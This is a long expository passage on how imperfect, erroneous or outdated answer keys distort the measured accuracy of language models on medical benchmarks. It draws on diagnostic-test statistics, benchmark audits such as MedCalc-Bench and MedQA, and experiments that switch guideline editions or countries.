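On yes-or-no questions, a faulty reference can distort a model's measured sensitivity and specificity much more than its overall score. Suppose a model again sorts patient messages by urgency, and 2,000 of the 20,000 messages are truly urgent, a prevalence of 10%. The model's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. The panel that supplies the reference answers has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and its errors are independent of the model's.

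The panel flags 1,800 of the urgent messages and 5% of the 18,000 others (900), for a total of 2,700. The model flags 95% of the 1,800 (1,710) and 5% of the 900 (45). Its *apparent sensitivity*, the share of the panel's urgent messages that it flags, is therefore 1,755 out of 2,700, or 65%. The model appears to miss about a third of the urgent messages, but it actually misses one in twenty. Most of the apparent misses are messages that the panel flagged by mistake and the model correctly did not.

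In general, let *p* be the prevalence, Se and Sp the sensitivity and specificity of the test, and SeR and SpR those of the reference. Then

apparent sensitivity = [*p* × Se × SeR + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp)(1 − SpR)] / [*p* × SeR + (1 − *p*)(1 − SpR)].

Apparent sensitivity is the number of cases that the system being scored and the reference both call positive, rightly or wrongly, divided by the number that the reference calls positive. The same calculation for negative cases gives an apparent specificity of 94%, close to the true value. Overall agreement is 90%.

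The result also depends heavily on prevalence. With the same model and panel, the apparent sensitivity would be 90% if half of the messages were urgent, but 19% if only 1% were. At 1%, most of the panel's positives would be false alarms, which a good model would mark as not urgent. Two hospitals could therefore publish very different sensitivities for one model simply because their patients differ.

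This problem is much older than language models. Gart and Buck's *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies* (*American Journal of Epidemiology*, 1966) set out a probabilistic model for comparing two fallible tests. Staquet, Rozencweig and colleagues (1981) stressed that when the reference is imperfect, prevalence affects even a test's apparent sensitivity. Both teams also derived formulas for calculating the true values from the apparent ones when the reference's error rates are known.

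A test can look poor because it is more accurate than its reference. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, simulated a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, a reference with 80% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and a prevalence of 30%. The formula gives the test an apparent sensitivity of 53%.

All of these figures assume independent errors. Vacek showed in 1985 how dependence between the errors of two tests changes the estimates of their accuracy. If the model's errors on the 20,000 messages overlap with the panel's as much as possible, its 900 false alarms are the same 900 as the panel's, and the panel also missed all 100 of the urgent messages that the model misses. The model's true sensitivity and specificity are still 95%, but its apparent sensitivity rises from 65% to 100% solely because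 of the overlap.

In medicine, two tests often miss the same cases for a physical reason. A mild parasitic infection, for example, tends to be missed by both because the patient carries fewer parasites, which makes the infection harder to find by any method. Moderate dependence between tests may do little harm. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated hidden factors that influence two tests at once, and found that ignoring them generally caused only a small bias in latent class estimates. The greatest dependence came from a yes-or-no factor with a very strong effect on both tests. An outdated recommendation that both the model and the key's author learned is such a factor.

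### Why models and keys make the same mistakes

Besides training on the guidelines used to write the keys, a model may have trained on the benchmark itself, which researchers call *contamination*. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched a large collection of training text for entries from well-known benchmarks. It classed as contaminated 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and 16.2% of those in its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. If the training text includes the answers along with the questions, a model can memorize wrong answers as easily as right ones.

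Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced wrong labels that benchmark builders had copied from older datasets into newer ones, sometimes in many variants. A model trained on one of these datasets can then learn errors that also appear in another's answer key.

Comparing models with each other provides further evidence. If models from different companies make the same mistakes, those mistakes probably have a common source, which may also have misled whoever wrote the key. Shared mistakes also matter directly when a model writes the key or grades the answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models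 on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs of more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often.

However, a faulty key can produce this pattern by itself. When two models both correctly answer an item whose key is wrong, they appear to share a wrong answer. If two models are each 80% accurate and err independently, and the key to a four-option test is wrong on 10% of items, their answers will agree on about 62% of the questions marked wrong for both. For two models that are each 95% accurate, the figure is 92%. Agreement between strong models on "wrong" answers may therefore show only that the key is wrong.

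Some studies are less open to this objection. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models for rough numerical estimates and found that their average errors on each item correlated at about 0.65, using measures that limit the influence of outliers. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the shared error by only about 5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) used forecasts, which events eventually settle, and found that the errors of models from three companies correlated at 0.77 on average. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from the same questions.

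Choosing a judge from another company's model family may reduce favoritism, but it leaves most shared errors in place. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models on true and false claims, some as simple as whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two. In one analysis, which read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, errors correlated at 0.36 within a model family and at 0.26 between families. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% between them, and with a second way of reading the verdicts it rose slightly.

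Gorbett and colleagues split the chance that two models are both wrong into two parts:

chance that both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors. The first part is the overlap that chance would produce, and the second is the excess.

The same formula applies to a model and a key. Suppose the key is wrong on 10% of items, its errors correlate with the model's at 0.3, and the two give the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. The 95% model then scores 88.9% instead of 85.7%, and the 80% model scores 79.0% instead of 72.7%. The better model's lead shrinks from 13 points to about ten. If correlations between models and keys resemble those between models, they will usually narrow the gaps in a ranking rather than reverse it. A reversal requires the weaker model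 to share many more of the key's errors than the better model does.

Using a model's answers as the key causes a related distortion. Kim and colleagues tried this with several models and found that each key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that produced it and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A stronger model gets no credit for a correct answer when the key is wrong.

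Replacing the single model with a panel adds fewer independent opinions than the panel's size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole set. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. Using that vote as the key would mark many of the best model's correct answers wrong.

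Free-text advice may be more exposed to shared failures than multiple-choice answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions in both formats. At least one model got each question right when given options, but all the models failed the same ten when they had to answer in free text. The key was the same in both formats, so errors in it are unlikely to explain the difference. Lucky guesses among the options explain part of it, and the use of five model judges to grade the free-text answers adds some uncertainty.

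Shared errors can leave a ranking unchanged if they raise every model's score by a similar amount. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 47 public models and found that contamination inflated their scores largely uniformly. Land and Bikel found an exception among *reward models*, which developers use to score answers while training other models. On items whose labels looked wrong, one reward model agreed with the label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have been trained on overlapping data or tuned too closely to the benchmark. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, that difference would raise the model's score by two points relative to its peers, more than separated the three leading models in the word sense comparison.

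## Audits that re-check published answer keys

Researchers audit an answer key by answering its questions again and comparing the new answers with the published ones. This lets them estimate how many of the published answers are wrong and how often models repeat the wrong ones. Audits take a lot of expert time, so most cover only part of a benchmark, and the choice of that part strongly affects the result.

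### The MedCalc-Bench audit

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can calculate a medical score, such as an estimate of kidney function, from a patient's case notes. Its 1,047 test items use 55 calculators, and an answer counts as correct if it falls within 5% of the key. To produce the key, GPT-3.5 matched notes to questions, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, and Python scripts calculated the score from those facts.

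*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited the test set in three phases. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, checked each published answer five times, along with the record of how the benchmark's builders had derived it. The team counted an answer as a likely error if the model flagged it as wrong in at least four of the five runs, which happened for 279 items (26.6%). In one, GPT-4 had apparently mistaken the patient's hemoglobin for albumin, another blood protein, and the notes did not give the albumin level. In another, a script counted one part of a coma score twice. A physician on the team reviewed seven of the flagged answers and agreed with the model's assessment of all seven.

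In the second phase, the same model recalculated every answer without seeing the key. It could reply "unknown" if the notes lacked something it needed. The five runs agreed closely enough to produce a new answer for 887 items. The new answer differed from the published one by more than 5% on 220 of these and was "unknown" on another 66. These two groups make up 27.3% of the test set. Ye and colleagues consider this a minimum because the runs did not agree on the other 160 items, which are probably hard cases with unreliable answers. The first phase gave almost the same figure, but this is weak confirmation because the same model did both phases.

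In the third phase, three physicians on the team recalculated 50 items, one physician per item, without seeing the published or recomputed answers. Their results matched the recomputed answer on 37 items (74%) and the published answer on 10 (20%).

The 20% accuracy applies only to the 50 items, which the team drew from the 286 disputed ones, favoring those with the largest disagreements. If 20% of all 286 disputed answers were right, along with all 601 published answers that the recomputation had confirmed, about three quarters of the 887 answers would be right. But no physician checked any of the 601, and GPT-4 and Gemini may sometimes have misread a note in the same way.

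Some items had no single right answer. The physicians noted that many case histories cover weeks or months, but the question does not specify whether to calculate the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. Other answers depend on which edition of a guideline is used. To compare opioids, doctors convert each dose into an equivalent dose of morphine. For 80 mg of methadone a day, older CDC guidance multiplies by 12 to get 960 mg, while current guidance multiplies by 4.7 to get 376 mg. Some US states still publish the older factors.

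### What the corrected labels changed

Ye and colleagues then graded four leading models from early 2026 against both answer keys. On the 887 items, the models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original key and 16 to 23 points higher against the new one. Part of the gap, up to 7.4 points, comes from the 66 "unknown" items. The original key always contains a value, so a model that rightly declined to answer one of these items lost the point.

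The models' scores under the original key were almost certainly too low, but how much too low is less certain. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied most of the new answers, and the 887 items are those on which its five runs agreed, so they are probably the easier ones. If the tested models share some of Gemini's misreadings, the new key marks those errors as correct.

Errors in an answer key can also get into models, because developers reuse benchmark labels for training. To measure the effect, the team trained two identical copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on the same 4,593 items. They rewarded one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching recomputed ones. Both copies started at 28% on the 50 items that the physicians had answered. By the end of training, the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38.4%. The copy trained on the recomputed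 labels averaged 51.9%, which is 13.5 points higher from the change in labels alone.

That gain amounts to about seven items and is also specific to the 50 on which the two sets of labels differ most. On all 887 items, the gap was 8.7 points, but the recomputed labels also served as the reference there, which favors the copy trained on such labels. The advantage was about one point on MedQA and two later revisions of MedCalc-Bench, so the bad labels mainly hurt performance on the task they labeled.

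MedCalc-Bench has since gone through several published revisions, and Ye and colleagues estimate that one of them replaced about 70% of the test items and labels. A MedCalc-Bench score now means little without the version number. Ye and colleagues infer from their own attempt to reproduce the results that Anthropic used the original version for figures it published in January 2026.

### Facts that changed after the key was written

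Most of the faulty answers in MedCalc-Bench had been wrong from the start. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked instead for answers that had gone out of date in five general-knowledge benchmarks. SelfAware, for example, dates from 2023 and gives China as the most populous country, although India has since overtaken it.

A language model first picked out the *time-sensitive* questions, whose correct answers can change. An automated pipeline then searched Wikipedia and the web in July 2025 for the current answers. For each of the *N* time-sensitive questions, let *y* be the key's answer, *y*\* the answer found by the search, and *ŷ* the answer of the model under test. Jiang and colleagues define three measures:

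Dataset Drift Score = (number of questions with *y* ≠ *y*\*) / *N*

Evaluation Misleading Rate = (number with *ŷ* = *y*\* and *ŷ* ≠ *y*) / *N*

Temporal Alignment Gap = (number with *ŷ* = *y*\* − number with *ŷ* = *y*) / *N*

If the search results are right, the drift score corresponds to the key error rate *e* in the earlier equation for shared errors, the misleading rate to *e* × *t*, and the gap to *e* × (*t* − *q*), the amount by which the key understates the model's accuracy.

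The drift scores ranged from 24% to 64%, but they apply only to the time-sensitive questions. Multiplying each score by the benchmark's share of such questions gives a much lower rate for the benchmark as a whole.

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated answers among them | Outdated answers among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 14% | 64% | 8.8% |
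| Natural Questions (2019) | 10% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 20% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11% | 28% | 3.2% |

The effect on a model's overall score is smaller still. GPT-4o-mini's gap of 15.6 points on the time-sensitive part of TruthfulQA comes to about three points on the full benchmark.

Reviewers checked 105 of the replacement answers found by search and judged 89.5% accurate, so search errors could account for as much as ten points of each drift score. The paper's estimate that 64% of the time-sensitive BoolQ answers are outdated is also inconsistent with its other results. GPT-4o-mini matched the search answer on 77.8% of these questions and the key on 73.3%, so it must have matched both on at least 51%. The key and the search answer agree on those questions, so at most 49% of the key's answers can be outdated. A language model judged whether each pair of answers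 matched, and inconsistent judgments may explain the discrepancy.

Jiang and colleagues also conclude that an old key penalizes newer models more. They base this on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, both from 2024, which generally had the highest misleading rates, up to 24% and 22%. Llama 2, from 2023, had rates between 9% and 15%. The conclusion is plausible, since a newer model has had more chance to learn the current answer. But Llama 3.2, released in the same month as Qwen2.5-14B, had rates of only 9% to 11%. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B may also have matched the new reference more often because they helped to produce it. GPT-4o-mini extracted answers from the Wikipedia results, and Qwen2.5-14B decided when the web search had found enough.

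An outdated key can also make scores too high. On BoolQ, all four Llama models matched the old answers more often than the current ones, by 8 to 12 points. BoolQ normally supplies a passage with each question, and with the passage included, all eight models matched the old answers more often, by up to 21 points. The passages were as old as the key, so the benchmark supplied the errors that the models shared with the key. Medical benchmarks that include an excerpt from a guideline may have the same problem, but testing whether models have learned the revised guidelines requires separate experiments.

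### Physicians re-read the exam questions

*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) reports an unusually complete review of MedQA, the benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam. A Google team developing the medical model Med-Gemini had at least three US physicians answer each of the 1,273 test questions and then assess the key. Committees of three agreed unanimously that 3.8% of the questions lacked necessary information, such as a figure. Another 2.9% probably had a wrong answer in the key, and 0.7% had more than one correct answer. When a majority was enough to reject a question, the team discarded up to 20.9% of the test. The share of questions judged faulty therefore depends heavily on how much agreement is required to reject a question.

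Dropping the unanimously rejected questions raised Med-Gemini's score only from 91.1% to 91.8%. Such a small change implies that the model had matched the key on roughly four fifths of the dropped questions. Some of these matches were probably correct, since a key can be right even if the question is missing its figure. But an audit that looked only at Med-Gemini's apparent mistakes would have missed most of the defective questions.

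A later review shows how reviewers can affect the result. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) selected 319 MedQA questions, of which GPT-4 had missed 255 according to the key. Two clinicians answered each question without seeing the key, and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on it. On 97 questions (30%), neither chose the key's answer. The paper gives three possible reasons: the questions were hard, the key was wrong, or the clinicians, most of whom worked in the UK, followed different standards of practice. Because the team deliberately chose mostly questions that GPT-4 had missed, the 30% does not apply to MedQA as a whole.

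The clinicians could read GPT-4's full written answers, which may have persuaded them. One clinician reviewed all 319 questions and agreed with GPT-4 on about 201. Only 64 of GPT-4's answers matched the key, so this clinician agreed with the model on at least 137 of the 255 questions it had supposedly got wrong. Partway through the review, the team told the clinicians that the model did poorly on these questions. This clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, while the second reviewers' stayed at 54%.

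### Faulty keys among the hardest questions

As models improve, problems in the answer key account for a growing share of their apparent mistakes. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tested twelve models on medical physics calculations, and four got at least 99.3% of the items right. The paper re-examined the nine answers from these four models that had been marked wrong. Five contained real errors. The other four followed a published report on radiation shielding where the benchmark's items departed from it or left a factor unspecified.

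*From Small to Large* (2026) describes a broader audit, which Claude Opus 5.5 carried out on 612 medical questions that twelve models had answered. The four leading models had disagreed on 445 of them, and all twelve had missed another 107. The remaining 60 were a random sample of the questions all twelve had got right. Claude did not see these groupings or any model's answer, and it chose its own answer before judging the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then examined each of Claude's 136 objections, and 125 survived this review.

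Wrong keys were especially common where the models agreed on a different answer. At least eight models gave the same alternative answer on 94 of the questions that all twelve had missed, and the audit rejected the key on 59 of these. Removing all 125 questions with rejected keys raised every model's score by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that two models were no longer tied.

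Wrong answer keys are a problem for benchmarks that keep only hard questions. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, selected 862 questions from eight medical datasets, each answered correctly by fewer than half of the tested models. Such a filter removes easy questions but keeps those with a wrong key, because good models are marked wrong on them. If 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key and the filter keeps 100 questions, including all 30, the share with a wrong key rises from 3% to 30%.

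### Re-checking only the disagreements

Discrepant resolution re-checks only the questions on which a model and the answer key disagree. This can only raise the model's score, because every match still counts as correct and some mismatches are changed to correct.

Suppose 880 of a model's 1,000 answers match the key, a score of 88%. Reviewers check only the 120 mismatches and side with the model on 60, which raises the score to 94%. But on 40 of the 880 matches, the model and the key give the same wrong answer. The model is right on 840 of the matches and 60 of the mismatches, so its true accuracy is 90%. The review replaced a two-point underestimate with a four-point overestimate.

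Suppose the reviewers correct *T* key errors in the model's favor and there are *F* shared errors. The original score is then off by *F* − *T* items and the revised score by *F*. The revised score is more accurate only if *F* is less than half of *T*, which here means fewer than 30 shared errors.

This calculation assumes that the reviewers are always right. If they tossed a coin for each of the 120 mismatches, they would side with the model about 60 times and the revised score would again be about 94%, even if the key had no errors.

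Audits of AI benchmarks often re-examine labels only where a model disagrees with them. *DeepFact* (2026), a study of systems that check factual claims, did this with existing datasets. For one dataset, experts judged 30 of the 76 remaining disagreements without seeing the original label. Hiding the label keeps reviewers from deferring to it, but the audit still misses any wrong labels that the model agreed with. The physician phase of the MedCalc-Bench audit has the same limitation.

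Model judges can also overrule the answer key during grading, without anyone planning it. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, reports that some newer model judges can correct poor reference answers, and calls this both a benefit and an issue. A judge that overrules the key when a good answer contradicts it, but accepts answers that repeat the key's errors, will also raise scores.

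### The dispute over chlamydia tests

Diagnostic researchers argued about the same procedure in the 1990s. The older reference method for detecting chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, was to grow the bacteria in culture. New tests that amplified DNA were detecting cases that culture had missed, but these counted as false positives when researchers compared a new test with culture. Many researchers therefore retested the samples on which the two methods disagreed, often with another DNA-based test, and published the improved figures.

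Alula Hadgu, a statistician at the CDC, objected in *The Lancet* in 1996 that this procedure favored the new test. William Miller, an epidemiologist, analyzed the bias further in 1998. Retesting can inflate the measured sensitivity of even a useless test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are infected and culture finds 70 of them, with no false positives. The new test is a coin toss, so it comes up positive for 50 of the 100 infected people, a sensitivity of 50%. Those 50 include 15 of the 30 people whom culture missed. These 15 get a second, perfect test, which confirms that they are infected. The other 15 are negative on both methods and never get retested. The study therefore counts only 85 infected people, of whom 50 tested positive on the coin toss, and reports a sensitivity of 59%.

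The bias is worse if the second test tends to make the same mistakes as the new one, as two DNA-based tests might. The equivalent in an AI audit would be to settle disagreements with a model from the same family as the one under test.

Defenders of the practice replied that culture was known to miss infections, so the uncorrected figures were also biased, in the opposite direction. They also argued that retesting introduced little bias when the tests rarely gave false positives. Both points are reasonable, and the revised score is the better one when *F* is less than half of *T*. But *F* is unknown until someone checks the agreements.

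In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for imperfect references, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) note that experts typically advise against seeking further results only where a test and the reference disagree, but the practice remains in use. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* sought further results only for the 62 discrepant results and could not settle 34 of them. Agreement with the reference on positive samples still rose, to 95.3%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* is more cautious. It reports the extra tests but leaves them out of the performance figures, as does the information supplied with the approved product.

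### Checking a sample of the agreements

The remedy is to also re-check a random sample of the matches. In the example with 880 matches, reviewers might examine 100 and find that the model and the key are both wrong on five. At that rate, there would be 44 shared errors among the 880. The estimated accuracy is (880 − 44 + 60) / 1,000, or 89.6%, close to the true 90%.

A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ±3.5 points, nearly as large as the bias it is meant to remove. Checking 400 matches would reduce the margin to about ±1.3 points, but the reviewers would have to examine 520 items instead of 120. They should also see the matches and mismatches mixed together and unlabeled, because Recchia and colleagues' experience suggests that what reviewers have heard about the model may influence their verdicts.

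The audit in *From Small to Large* included 60 questions that all twelve models got right. It rejected 60 keys among the questions on which the leading models disagreed and at least 59 among those that every model missed, which leaves at most six rejected keys among the 60 questions that every model got right. An error rate of 10% would still be serious, since such questions can make up a large part of a benchmark, but the sample is too small to estimate the rate precisely. The auditor was also a language model and may well repeat an error that the other twelve shared with the key, so physicians are more useful reviewers for these questions.

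## Experiments that change the guideline's edition or country

Besides auditing existing answer keys for mistakes, researchers can choose questions whose answers differ between two countries' guidelines, or between two editions of one guideline, and measure how a model's score changes when they switch the reference answer.

### One patient, two reference plans

The most detailed experiment of this kind is part of the Google benchmark built from BMJ Best Practice. Some BMJ articles exist in a US edition and an international one, which also draws on British, European and other guidelines. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared 82 such pairs. A Gemini model listed the points on which doctors following different editions would act differently, ignoring differences in spelling, units and drug names. In a separate pass, the model checked each point against both texts. It kept the point only if it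 found that the editions disagreed and that the disagreement would change a decision, and if it rated its confidence at 4 out of 5 or higher. It then invented a patient whose care depends on the disagreement and wrote one reference plan for each edition. This produced 731 patients.

One example is a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and an otherwise low risk of heart disease. The US edition recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for everyone with type 2 diabetes between 40 and 75. The international edition follows NICE, which tells doctors to estimate the patient's cardiovascular risk first and routinely offer a statin only if it is at least 10% over ten years. This woman's estimated risk is 4.5%. The two editions could use the same estimate and still give different advice, because whether a woman at her level of risk should take a drug every day is partly a question of values.

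The model judge grades each plan on the benchmark's four-point scale. An adherent plan matches the edition's recommendation or offers an equally appropriate alternative, such as another drug of the same class. A minor deviation is safe but not ideal, such as leaving out routine monitoring. A moderate deviation is a significant omission or a poor choice that carries no immediate risk of severe harm. A major deviation is a dangerous error, such as an unsafe dose or a missed emergency. For the paired cases, the judge also receives a description of how the editions differ, and each reference plan lists the other edition's recommendation as something to avoid. A plan to start the woman on a statin therefore earns the point only when the case places her in the United States rather than England.

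### American answers for patients elsewhere

Seven Gemini models wrote plans for all the patients, using prompts that always stated where the patient lived. The models answered once without help, once with web search results, once with the matching edition of the article, and once with the edition for the wrong region. The table gives the average adherence, calculated from the averages and differences that Bergamaschi and colleagues report.

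| | US cases | International cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 69.2% | 58.1% | 11.1 points |
| Web search | 68.8% | 62.3% | 6.5 points |
| Matching article | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 points |

Without help, the models scored 11.1 points higher on the American versions of the same patient cases. Some plans for patients abroad used local terms, such as 999 for an ambulance, but applied American thresholds. A reader in London could easily mistake such a plan for British advice.

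Web search raised scores by 4.2 points on the international cases and lowered them by 0.4 points on the American ones. Giving the models the matching article helped much more, and for most of the larger models it nearly closed the gap between the two sets of cases. This suggests that the international cases are not much harder in themselves, and that the smaller models had trouble finding the relevant rule in a long article. When the models received the edition for the wrong region, their scores fell sharply on both sets.

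The 11.1-point gap applies only to questions on which the editions disagree. If such questions made up a tenth of a benchmark and the models did equally well on the rest, the overall scores for the two regions would differ by about one point. The models also wrote a new plan for each location, so the gap does not measure the effect of grading a plan against the wrong country's key. That effect could be much larger, because a model that followed the international edition perfectly would lose the point on nearly every one of these patients if the key came from the US edition.

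### When the article changes

BMJ also revised 283 of the US articles between December 2025 and September 2026. According to the Gemini comparison, 140 of them had clinically important changes. That is about 40% of the collection's 354 US articles in nine months. Individual recommendations went out of date much more slowly in the Spanish study, but the two results are compatible because each article contains many recommendations. The 140 articles yielded 630 cases, each written so that what the patient should receive depends on the revision.

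In one case, a 57-year-old man has mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. The older edition recommended a drug for such patients only if their risk was at least 10%, so it would have advised him only to change his diet and habits. The revised edition follows the 2025 American guideline, which introduced a new risk calculator and lowered the threshold to 7.5%, and it recommends that he also take a drug.

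The models averaged 70.9% without help when graded against the revised articles. Web search raised the average by 4.6 points, and giving the models the revised article raised it by 15.0. Every model did much worse with the superseded article than with no article. Models evidently follow the text they receive, which is useful if a hospital supplies its current protocol but harmful if it supplies an old one.

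These scores measure adherence to the latest edition, which is not always the better supported one. The old calculator put the man's risk at 8.1%, so the estimate barely changed. The new threshold reflects a judgment about how much risk justifies long-term medication, and a doctor who disagreed with it would not be making a factual error. Some revisions also rest on weak grounds, as critics argued about the American vaccine schedule of January 2026. The Google pipeline used a model with web search to check whether clinical evidence supported each revision, but evidence can support a new recommendation without being stronger than the evidence for the old one.

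### How far to trust the Gemini judge

Every step used Gemini models, so if one misread a difference between two editions, the reference plan would contain an error, and the models under test might make the same mistake and get credit for it. This would inflate the scores, but it would affect the gap between regions only if misreadings were more common for one region. Bergamaschi and colleagues did not test models from other companies, which may not lean toward American practice to the same degree.

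The team compared the judge with physicians on 200 ordinary American cases, and the two gave the same grade on 89%. This figure is probably too high, because the physicians saw an earlier version of the judge's grade before giving their own and the team adjusted the judge's instructions to fit the same 200 cases. Even so, the judge passed 13 of the 42 plans that the physicians had marked down. As the paper acknowledges, nobody has yet checked the judge on the regional or revised cases, so there are no error rates for correcting the scores on those cases.

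### The same answers under old and new verdicts

To measure the effect of the answer key alone, an evaluator has to score the same set of answers twice, once with each version of the key. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, did this with systematic reviews of medical evidence published by Cochrane, which updates many of its reviews. A language model turned each review's aim into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information). Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed at some point for 512 of them. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked and corrected these 512 by hand.

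One question is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2011 review called for larger trials, so the verdict was "not enough information". By 2019 there was enough evidence to conclude that the drugs may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly. The older verdict fairly summarized the evidence in 2011, but an answer key that still contained it would now be out of date.

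Eight models answered the 512 questions from memory. Vladika and colleagues scored the answers against the last outdated verdict and then against the latest one. They used the F1 score, which combines how often the model is right when it gives a verdict with how many of the questions with that verdict it correctly identifies. The figures below are averages over the three verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 100. The changes are the differences between the two columns, and for OLMo and BioMistral they differ slightly from those printed in the paper.

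| Model | Outdated verdicts | Latest verdicts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | −1.0 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | −2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | −3.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | −1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | −4.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | +3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | +7.4 |

Six of the eight models scored higher against the outdated verdicts than against the new ones. The same Llama 3.3 answers ranked last under the outdated verdicts and second under the new ones.

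Vladika and colleagues interpret the differences as a sign of memorized, outdated knowledge. They have some direct evidence for this, because the titles of older reviews appear more often than those of newer ones in OLMo's public training data. But the scores are weak evidence. Random guessing would score about 33 under either key, and most of the models barely beat that or fell below it. The most common verdict also changed, from "not enough information" in the outdated key (237 of 512) to "supported" in the latest one (221). A program that answered "supported" to every question would therefore gain about 4.8 points from the switch to the latest key, and one that always answered "not enough information" would lose about 5.2. Most of the changes in the table are no larger than that, so a model's preference for one verdict could explain them without any difference in what it knows.

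### Offering the old answer as an option

Multiple-choice questions can test more directly whether a model gives outdated advice. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared successive editions of guidelines and wrote 721 questions about the differences. Each question names the newer edition's year and has five options: the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible recommendations that match neither edition, and "I don't know".

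GPT-5 chose the current answer on 70.7% of the questions and the outdated one on 15.1%. Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, chose the current answer on 53.6% and the outdated one on 27.1%. If the answer key had come from the older editions, GPT-5 would have dropped from second to thirteenth among the 14 models, and Llama-3.2-3B would have ranked first.

These percentages are measured values of *t* and *q* in the earlier equation for shared errors, where *t* is the share of faulty items that a model answers correctly and *q* is the share on which it repeats the key's wrong answer. Suppose that 10% of a benchmark's answers are outdated and that models behave on those items as they did here.

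GPT-5: measured score − true accuracy = 0.10 × (0.151 − 0.707), or −5.6 points.

Llama-3.2-3B: measured score − true accuracy = 0.10 × (0.271 − 0.536), or about −2.7 points.

An outdated key would understate both models' scores, but GPT-5's by more, so its lead would shrink by about three points. That is enough to reorder models with similar scores, but far less than the 19-point swing in the earlier made-up example, where one model had learned only the old guidance. All 14 models would score too low against an outdated key, because each chose the current answer more often than the outdated one.

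*Facts Fade Fast* suggests the opposite, since most of the models it tested scored slightly higher against the old answer key. One possible reason is that Guan and colleagues' questions state the year of the newer guideline, which may steer a model toward the newer answer. Ordinary benchmark questions rarely mention an edition, so *q* could be higher for them.

An evaluator who can't update an old key can make its answers correct by adding a date to the question, as in "According to the 2018 guideline." However, when Guan and colleagues asked for the older edition's advice in this way, models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on the current editions. In another test, they asked models whether they agreed with the old and the new recommendation as of each year from 2000 to 2026. A model that dated the change correctly would switch from one to the other in the year of the revision.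 GPT-5 switched at about the right year in only 3.6% of the cases, and in 78% its answers followed no consistent pattern. Adding a date therefore corrects the key, but the question then tests medical history, which models do badly on and most patients don't need.

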